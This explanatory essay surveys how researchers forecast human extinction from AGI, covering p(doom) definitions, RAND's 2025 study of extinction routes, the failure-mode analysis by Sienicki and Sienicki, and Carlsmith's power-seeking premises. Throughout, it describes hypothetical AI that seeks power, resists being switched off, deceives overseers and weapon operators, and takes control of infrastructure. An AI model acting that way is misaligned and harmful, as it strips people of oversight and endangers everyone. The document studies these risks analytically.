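# Whether AGI could cause human extinction, and how the risk is forecast

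## What it means to forecast human extinction from AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across most cognitive work. Some researchers think that building it could kill every human, while others think the idea is close to fantasy. People on both sides have estimated the probability, and their estimates span nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, calls any such figure a wild guess and thinks the danger is much smaller than that of nuclear war.

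People informally call such a figure p(doom), the probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that it is a subjective estimate with no standard method. "Doom" also has no fixed meaning. Some people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Estimates can also cover different causes and dates, so two people who both say 10% may be forecasting different things.

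### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI works in one domain or a few. A chess engine, for example, beats any human at chess but can do nothing else. Some systems are harder to classify. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is often called narrow, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) classifies its third version as general-purpose because biologists can adapt such models to many tasks.

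AGI has no agreed test. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight common definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND. One requires a system to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A stricter one requires it to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another is based on economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution rather than on skill. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used a well-educated adult as the standard and adapted human psychological tests to ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% on their scale and GPT-5 scored 57%.

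Whether a given generation of models counts as AGI can depend on the test. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework places frontier language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI", according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). But *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models are already a kind of AGI. Her evidence was that the company's model Claude codes about as well as its top engineers.

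The definition of AGI matters to anyone who has to act on a forecast. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. The definition matters for extinction forecasts in particular because a less demanding one makes the date of AGI earlier, but the system that meets it would be less powerful.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An example would be an AI that outperforms the best humans in science, engineering, strategy and persuasion by as much as a chess engine outperforms a grandmaster. Many arguments that AI could cause human extinction are about superintelligence, with AGI as the stage before it. Forecasters call the transition from AGI to superintelligence "takeoff" and disagree about whether it would take weeks or decades.

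### Four endpoints

Human extinction is the death of all humans, though some forecasters use a slightly looser definition. The forecasting tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. More than eight billion people are alive, so even under that definition, over 99.9999% of them would have to die.

In permanent disempowerment, people survive but permanently lose the ability to shape their future. It can begin without a disaster, and people might be quite comfortable living under it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gradual version in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI until there is no realistic way to reverse the process.

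Existential catastrophe is the broad term for extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why analysts want a term this broad, giving the examples of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world forever and a nuclear war after which technological civilization never returns. Her preferred definitions are based on the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, so the term includes a value judgement. For instance, she notes that the replacement of humans by another intelligent and sentient species need not count as a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, even if every human were dead.

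In the forecasts discussed here, a global catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger explains that his team asked about this separately from extinction. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each took decades to kill about a fifth of the world's people.

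A coherent forecaster cannot give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe, because existential catastrophe, as usually defined, includes extinction. Disempowerment and mass death can each happen without the other, so a forecaster can coherently give either one the higher probability. A global catastrophe could also fall far short of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to show why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, not only that AI could do terrible damage.

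Survey questions often don't separate these outcomes. A much-cited 2023 question to AI researchers, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapts, combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who expects humans to survive, well cared for but permanently disempowered, would give the same answer as one who expects no humans to survive.

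### AI as the cause and AI as the tool

An AI system might cause human extinction through its own actions, against the wishes of everyone involved, or people might use one to cause it, for example by having it help them design a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues classify the first case as malfunction and the second as malicious use. Their malfunctions include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

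The most commonly proposed cause of a loss of control is misalignment, meaning that a system has goals or dispositions its makers did not intend. In one small laboratory experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location instead of the coin, since both goals had led to the same behavior in training. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a far worse case would not require an AI to hate humans either.

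Bengio and colleagues say that a loss of control would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, are inclined to do so, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about whether all three conditions will ever be met. Some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

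A forecast can change a good deal depending on whether it covers one route or both. The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that people use AI to reach the same end in other ways. Some cases are hard to assign to either route. If a company rushes out a poorly tested system because a rival is ahead, and the system then escapes control, both a human decision and the machine's behavior caused the result.

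### Probability without a track record

On the subjective interpretation, a probability of human extinction is a degree of belief. It can't be a frequency, like an insurer's estimate of the chance of a house fire, because there are no past human extinctions to count. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin that has already landed under someone's hand. The coin is either heads or tails, so "50%" describes the observer's ignorance and means that the observer would accept a bet on heads at even odds. A 10% chance of extinction is the same kind of statement, although the bet is hypothetical because nobody would be alive to collect if extinction happened.

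A rational person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability and be revised as evidence comes in. These requirements rule out giving extinction 20% and existential catastrophe 10%, but they are weak enough to let one person give 0.1% and another 90% to the same event. Greaves distinguishes a person's actual credence from the evidential probability, which is how likely the evidence makes the event, regardless of what anyone believes. Published estimates are reports of credence, though a policymaker would much rather have the evidential probability.

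Starting from ignorance and splitting the chances evenly does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* shows why with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Spreading the chances evenly over side lengths gives a 1/2 chance that a cube's side is under half a foot. Those same cubes have faces under a quarter of a square foot, so spreading the chances evenly over face areas gives 1/4, and doing so over volumes gives 1/8. A forecaster who knows nothing about AI has the same difficulty, because the "neutral" answer depends on how the forecaster divides up the possible futures. Some philosophers conclude that in complete ignorance it is better to give a range, or no number at all. Hinton, who does give a number, told CNN that anyone doing so "is really just making a wild guess".

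Forecasters on ordinary questions can check how accurate they were once the outcome is known. The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

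The score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Averages of such scores over many questions are used to identify superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. They make up about 1.5% of a pool of people keen enough to volunteer, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024).

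This scoring method can't properly test forecasts of extinction, because they can only ever be scored if humanity survives. If one person said 1% and another 10%, and humanity is still here at the deadline, they score 0.0001 and 0.01. The lower forecast gets the better score, but both forecasters thought survival was likely, so the result is weak evidence about who was right. A hundred independent questions of the same kind would soon separate them, since one would expect about one event and the other about ten, but human extinction can't be tested repeatedly. In a 2013 observation quoted in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), the writer Nassim Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock noted that nobody had worked out how to run a tournament that tests probabilities below 1%. Sarma and colleagues found that AGI forecasting also lacks resolved forecasts to check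 anyone against, and they warn that accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

### Windows, conditions and an identity

The forecast window is the period in which an event must happen to count. "Extinction by 2100" and "extinction within five years of AGI" (roughly the subject of one question on the forecasting platform Metaculus) have different windows, and the second has no calendar date until AGI arrives. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Even a small hazard rate adds up over a long window, so a probability given without a window is not very informative.

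An unconditional probability is the chance of an event, all things considered. Metaculus users' mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). A conditional probability is the chance of one event if another occurs, such as extinction given AGI. Forecasters can leave a condition unstated. They may be estimating the chance of disaster if nobody does anything to prevent it, or the chance after everyone has tried, and the two estimates can differ greatly.

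For any date T, the two kinds of probability fit together like this:

P(extinction by T) = P(AGI by T) × P(extinction by T | AGI by T) + P(no AGI by T) × P(extinction by T | no AGI by T)

The vertical bar means "given". P(AGI by T) is a technology forecast, the probability that someone builds AGI by date T. P(extinction by T | AGI by T) is the probability that humanity is extinct by T if someone builds AGI by then. P(no AGI by T) is one minus P(AGI by T). P(extinction by T | no AGI by T) is the probability that humanity is extinct by T if no one builds AGI by then, for example because of a pandemic or nuclear war.

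That last term can also include extinction caused by AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says AI could conceivably cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. The probability of extinction given AGI includes extinctions that AGI doesn't cause, such as one from an asteroid that strikes after AGI arrives, so a forecaster who wants to estimate AI's share of the risk has to ask about causes separately.

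Two forecasters can give the same total probability of extinction while disagreeing about how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose one thinks AGI by T is 90% likely, with a 5% chance of extinction if it arrives and 1% if it does not. The total is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 4.6%. Suppose another thinks AGI by T is only 10% likely, with a 37% chance of extinction if it arrives and 1% if it does not. That total is 0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.01, which is also 4.6%. If both learned that AGI would arrive by T, the first forecaster's estimate would rise only to 5%, while the second's would rise to 37%.

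The terms also depend on how AGI is defined. A less demanding definition raises P(AGI by T) and usually lowers the chance of extinction given AGI, so a conditional estimate made for one definition cannot simply be multiplied by a P(AGI by T) made for another.

### How the question became public

The worry that machines could overtake humans is much older than modern AI. In Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a people have destroyed their machines for fear of being overtaken. In *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, a paper published after his death, Alan Turing suggested that machines might one day take control. For decades, mostly novelists, a few philosophers and a small circle of researchers wrote about the subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wider readership.

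After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many people could see for themselves what language models did. In March 2023, many experts and business leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on the largest AI experiments. Hinton resigned from Google that spring to speak freely about the risks, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recounts.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, among the signatories. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. According to the preamble on the center's *Statement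 on AI Risk* page, the statement was meant to make such concerns easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them.

Some critics complained that AI makers who issued such warnings were hyping their own products and drawing attention away from harms already happening. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied in Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction experts warn* that society could deal with both, and that nobody was saying GPT-4 posed such a threat. The sentence itself gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

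## RAND's study of whether AI could kill every human

In May 2025, two years after that statement, RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines how AI could physically kill everyone. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the hypothesis rested on the idea that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe them out with any tool it might have. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, so they tried to build one.

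The RAND researchers assumed an AI was trying to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They did not count the collapse of civilization or billions of deaths as success. They then examined how an AI might exploit dangers that people already regard as existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and what obstacles it would face.

Starting from known dangers let the team base its calculations on evidence such as warhead counts and the record of past plagues. It also limits what the study can rule out, because the failure of three routes would not show that there is no fourth. The Existential Risk Observatory raised this objection in a LessWrong post, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that an advanced AI would have no reason to confine itself to methods RAND's researchers could think of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*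 (2026) makes a related point, that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. That is fair, but researchers can't assess whether a route is feasible unless someone can describe it. One commenter on the LessWrong post said that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked the critics for an example of a strategy that RAND had missed.

### Nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering

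The team considered three ways AI could cause a nuclear war, summarized in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI could use propaganda or false technical data to deceive the people with launch authority. Or it could gain unauthorized control of the weapons if safeguards were weak.

None of these led to extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, Vermeer writes, some people would probably survive. Humanity is too spread out to target directly, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, though that could still be enough to kill every human. The conclusion depends on the team's judgement that a single nuclear winter, the cold and dark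 caused by smoke from burning cities, is unlikely to wipe out humanity.

The report also qualifies its verdict by noting that survivors of a collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population remained. Others rate the nuclear danger higher than RAND does. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that lists both nuclear war and malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century, though unlikely ones. Some of that disagreement may be about wording, because the article's summary refers to "an apocalypse", which can leave survivors.

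The team could not say whether a pathogen was likely to cause extinction, but did not rule it out. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

The team thought that engineered pathogens could probably come close to total lethality. The bigger obstacle is that people are dispersed, and a disease kills only those it reaches. If 0.1% of humanity stayed isolated, about eight million people would survive a disease that killed everyone else. Communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, so an AI would have to find them and kill them some other way.

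Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people would move to wherever they could still live, even to the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more powerful than carbon dioxide, and some of these last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave no habitable place on Earth.

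The report calls this "a true extinction threat" but says that AI's role in causing it is unclear. The team found a physical way to kill everyone, but no convincing account of how an AI would carry it out. Because the hypothesis was about AI, this finding refutes only half of it.

An attacker could also combine routes. For example, a pathogen would not have to be as lethal if the survivors then faced another kind of attack. Assessing each route separately can therefore understate the danger from an AI that could use several at once, as the report acknowledges.

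### Four capabilities and what to watch

From these cases the team derived four things that an AI would need:

1. It would need the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would need to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover what it was doing.
4. It would need to keep operating without human maintainers, because power stations and data centers would fail as society collapsed.

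Vermeer's team concluded that an attempt would fail if any one of these was missing. By the argument about dispersal, no single blow could kill everyone. The attacker would therefore have to outlast its human maintainers to continue the attack.

A person could give an AI the objective of causing extinction. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the usual argument that an AGI with the goal of saving humans from harm would not make them extinct, then adds that anyone with access to a powerful AGI could try to use it to subjugate everyone else. Someone who wanted extinction could use one in the same way, and the AI would only need to be obedient and capable.

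The four requirements also serve as indicators that governments could monitor: AI systems that pursue harmful objectives or deceive the people overseeing them, AI gaining control of weapons and industrial plants, and robots that could keep infrastructure running without people. Vermeer notes that developers are already trying to build more autonomous systems and have seen AI capable of scheming and deception. He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

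RAND's team thought that an AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots to carry out a biological attack. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that such robots may not be far off, and that an AI could hire people or talk them into doing the work.

Other indicators would help detect an attack no matter who was behind it. Disease surveillance could reveal an unusual outbreak, and international monitoring could reveal large-scale production of dangerous gases. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, limits on these gases and fewer nuclear weapons, all of which would reduce the risk of extinction even if AI never posed such a risk.

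### Why the study gives no probability

Vermeer says that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 somewhere between 0 and 10%, and that his team doubted the value of such numbers for making policy. Its method could not have produced one anyway. For deliberate extinction by an AI, the probability is:

P(extinction) = P(an AI tries) × P(it succeeds | it tries)

The team set the first factor aside and asked whether the second could be above zero. A scenario consistent with physics shows that an event is possible, but the event's probability could still be one in ten or one in ten million.

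There is a good case for stopping there, because a government can use a list of obstacles, unlike a figure of 3%, to decide what to strengthen. But Vermeer also argues against shutting down AI development, on the ground that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". Some optimists would add that AI could protect people from pathogens and nuclear weapons, an argument that *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces through the reasoning of five speakers. Whether the benefits are worth the risk depends on how large the risk is, though, and a 10% chance of extinction would justify far more caution than a 0.001% chance. The study gives no way to distinguish between these, so it can't support Vermeer's conclusion or the opposite one.

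### An AI with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection is that RAND studied the wrong first step. It argues that people who seize power seldom kill the whole population, and instead show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The deaths amounted to about 0.01% of the population, which would be roughly a million people in today's world. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

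If an AI did gain lasting control, most of the obstacles RAND identified would shrink. The AI would no longer have to hide, and it could keep its human maintainers alive until it had built replacements for them. It could also spend decades looking for isolated communities. Dispersal, which protects humanity well against a single campaign that the rest of the world is resisting, would then protect it much less.

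*The Economics of p(doom)* has a formal way to express the point. It treats extinction after an AI takeover as a hazard that runs over time. If m(s) is the hazard rate at time s after the takeover, the probability that humanity is still alive at time t is:

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

If the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the first century, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year but halves every century, the chance that humanity survives forever is about 87%. Unlimited time therefore makes extinction likely only if the danger persists, for instance because the AI still has some reason to get rid of people. A forecast that ends in 2100 would not count an extinction that came a thousand years after a takeover.

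One commenter on LessWrong replied that the objection "moves the goalpost", since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. This seems right as a defense of the study, because the Observatory changes the question from whether an AI could kill everyone to whether it could take control of everyone. The second question needs separate evidence, and the Observatory does not show that RAND misjudged the lethality of nuclear war or disease.

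Rotterdam is weak evidence for this objection. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and most of them expected to live under the occupation. People who thought surrender meant extermination would have had far less reason to give in. The occupation also ended after five years, while an AI would need to control the whole world permanently. Even then, control wouldn't automatically lead to killing. A permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, so the objection raises estimates of permanent disempowerment more than estimates of extinction. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out a chain of premises about why an AI might seek power.

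The Observatory has a stronger case when it objects to how confident the summary is. Vermeer's article says it would be "very hard" for AI to get rid of everyone. The study supports this for an AI that attacks a world still able to fight back, but it did not examine an AI that had already won.

### Intention and side effects

RAND's team concluded that extinction by any of the three routes would not be plausible unless someone intentionally sought it. Vermeer says more bluntly that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident".

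Many people who worry about AI instead imagine extinction as a by-product. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a blog post in which Sam Altman said it was more likely that an AI would not care about humans either way and would wipe them out in pursuit of some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. Humans have driven many species extinct in this way, by clearing their habitats.

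*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines a strong version of the idea, the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. It considers what properties a model would need to be informative about the argument for this hypothesis, but does not establish that the hypothesis is true. Because the hypothesis concerns only goals pursued to the extreme, it would not cover an AI that pursued a goal moderately or that people could interrupt.

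RAND's reason for thinking that extinction would require intent is clearest in the geoengineering case. Manufacturing enough of the gases would take a long time, and people would stop it if they noticed, so whoever was responsible would have to hide it, and hiding production on that scale implies a purpose. This argument assumes that people could stop what they noticed. If they had already lost control of industry, nothing would need to be hidden, and an AI that expanded production without regard for the climate could make the planet uninhabitable even if extinction wasn't its goal. The dispute over intent, like the dispute over deadlines, therefore depends on whether humans could still intervene.

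### The failure-mode analysis of October 2026

In their paper dated 8 October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki start from the ways AI systems and the institutions around them can fail, and ask what would have to happen for such a failure to become permanent. RAND, by contrast, assumed a hostile AI and looked for weapons it could use.

The RAND study divides a path to catastrophe into stages, which need not always come in this order: a hazardous process has real effects in the world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, and preservation or recovery fails. Each transition needs its own evidence. For example, proof that an AI can disrupt a power grid does not show that the disruption would spread worldwide, or that people would be unable to recover.

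For AI systems that act on their own, the paper examines five properties: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence over time and strategic competence. These overlap with RAND's list, since access resembles control of physical systems and strategic competence includes anticipating how people will respond. But RAND's four capabilities are necessary conditions, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki say their five are not a checklist. A system with little autonomy could still help a malicious user, and a single brief action could have lasting consequences.

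They also drop the requirement of a hostile objective and explain more exactly how a badly chosen goal does damage. Suppose designers score possible actions by one measure while people care about another. The scores can differ without causing harm if both measures rank the actions in the same order. Harm becomes possible when an action that scores highest on the designers' measure would be unacceptable to people. Even then, restrictions on what the system may do could prevent it from taking that action.

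This weakens RAND's claim about intent without overturning it. Sienicki and Sienicki show how serious harm can arise when nobody wants it, but they do not trace an unintended failure to the death of the last human, which they themselves ask of an argument for extinction. They agree with RAND's team that dispersal is important and share its concern about combined failures. They add that separate systems can fail together because they rely on the same model or infrastructure, even if none of them causes the others to fail.

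Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability either, but they do show how one would break down. If C is a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent endpoint once C has happened, then:

P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C)

The last term covers cases such as gradual disempowerment. Suppose that C has a 10% chance. If Q is 98%, the route through catastrophe adds 0.2 percentage points to the total, and if Q is 80%, it adds 2. Two forecasters who agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe could therefore differ tenfold on the extinction risk it adds, because they disagree about how likely survivors are to recover. RAND's calculations about warheads and isolated communities help estimate one part of Q, the chance that somebody survives. They are much less informative about whether the survivors could rebuild, or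 whether they would be free to.

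## Carlsmith's chain of premises and the replies to it

RAND's researchers assumed that an AI was trying to kill everyone and did not ask why it would. The best-known account of how an AI could come to act against humanity is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work. He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity. He chose 2070 because many of his readers could expect to be alive then.

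Carlsmith worries about APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those plans. An APS system differs slightly from AGI because it has to outperform the best humans, but only at some tasks.

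### The six premises

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. Timelines (65%): by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives (80%): people will have strong reasons to build them, mainly because planning and awareness are useful for so many tasks. The other 20% is mostly the chance that collections of specialized systems could do the same work.
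3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
5. Disempowerment (40%): this will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
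6. Catastrophe (95%): losing power in this way will be an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

The cumulative probability is 52% after the incentives premise, 21% after alignment difficulty, 14% after high-impact failures and 5.4% after disempowerment. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that leads to the same outcome in ways the premises don't cover.

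Carlsmith's alignment premise requires a safe system to behave well only in the situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. He sees two reasons why even that could be hard. First, developers train AI on stand-ins for what they want, such as high ratings from human judges. Ratings work well while the judges can follow what the system is doing, but a system much cleverer than its judges could earn them by deception. Second, training selects for systems that perform well, and these may pursue different goals from their trainers', like the agent that learned to go to the coin's old location. Carlsmith's own example is that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use condoms.

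However, developers have options besides getting an AI's goals exactly right. They can limit its abilities, monitor it, keep it out of risky situations and train hard against any power-seeking they see. Carlsmith also expects ordinary testing to catch many problems, and fear of lawsuits, regulators and personal harm to make companies hesitate to release a system they do not trust.

### Why power is useful for almost any goal

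The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same subgoals. An AI that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to prove theorems would both need to keep running, and both would get further with more computers. Carlsmith takes a list of these subgoals from Nick Bostrom: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. The AI only has to recognize that these would help and that people might get in the way; it doesn't have to value the subgoals for their own sake or dislike humans.

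Counting options makes this more exact. Suppose an agent can bring about any of ten outcomes if it stays switched on, but only an eleventh if it lets someone switch it off. If each of the eleven is equally likely to be its favorite, there is a 10 in 11 chance that it will prefer to stay on. In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*, Carlsmith mentions similar formal results, in which a large class of objectives favors states with more options. One commenter doubted that many people who praise the theorems know which environments they apply to. A bigger problem is that developers don't draw an AI's goals at random. If training reliably produces an AI that prefers the outcome it gets by being switched off, it doesn't matter how many outcomes it could bring about by staying on.

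Some experimental evidence supports the basic idea. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying hidden and the seekers only for finding them, but both teams learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. The setting was very simple, though, and nobody was trying to train the behavior out.

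Skeptics say that plenty of intelligent people have no interest in ruling anyone. Carlsmith replies that this depends partly on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Similarly, if an AI could take power easily, even a weak interest in power could be enough to motivate it.

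People also hold back for moral reasons. Most rarely even consider murder as a way to get what they want, and training might give an AI a similar habit. Carlsmith accepts that this could work and says it would be great news if it were easy. But the AI would have to fully understand that power would serve its goals and still consistently not consider plans to gain it, which he thinks is "a delicate dance".

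### Different people, different products

Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters about the same premises. The superforecasters made their forecasts alone, then questioned one another as a team and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland, gave much higher estimates than Carlsmith or the superforecasters did.

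| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 30% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters agree more than their overall estimates suggest. The superforecasters' answers imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and his imply 14%. They disagree mainly about whether such a disaster would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, which he gave a 40% chance and they gave 5%. The superforecasters were also much less sure than he was that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but Carlsmith regards that as largely an ethical question, on which he sees less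 reason to defer to forecasters.

The superforecasters' answers changed Carlsmith's view only slightly. He did not find most of their written arguments persuasive, and their record on long-range questions is unproven. But he conceded that he would have become more confident if they had agreed with him, so to be consistent, he had to become a little less confident when they didn't.

Changing just two premises can transform the result. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's other numbers but raises alignment difficulty and disempowerment to Lifland's figures:

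0.65 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 19%

Suppose someone else lowers high-impact failures and disempowerment to the superforecasters' figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25%

The first estimate is nearly 80 times the second, although each person changed only two of the six numbers. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith wrote that multiplying low and high values for his own premises gave estimates from about 0.1% to about 40%. His best guess also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

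Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. The apparent close agreement with Carlsmith could easily be luck, because the inputs are so unstable.

### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

By his March 2022 talk, Carlsmith's estimate was above 10%. He had become more worried about every premise from incentives to disempowerment, and he suspected that using so many premises had lowered his estimate.

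Carlsmith explains the change further in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had given APS systems a 65% chance of being feasible by 2070 and catastrophe a 5% chance, which implied a 5/65, or about 8%, chance of catastrophe if such systems became feasible. He was therefore predicting that he would one day see machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion and be 92% sure that things would be fine. When he imagined seeing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

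Fear that people expect to feel later isn't always a good guide to risk. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who will think a crash more likely once the plane is in the air but should not raise their estimate today because of that. He trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen much more of what it is like by then. He calls this a judgement call, and a skeptic could reasonably make the opposite one.

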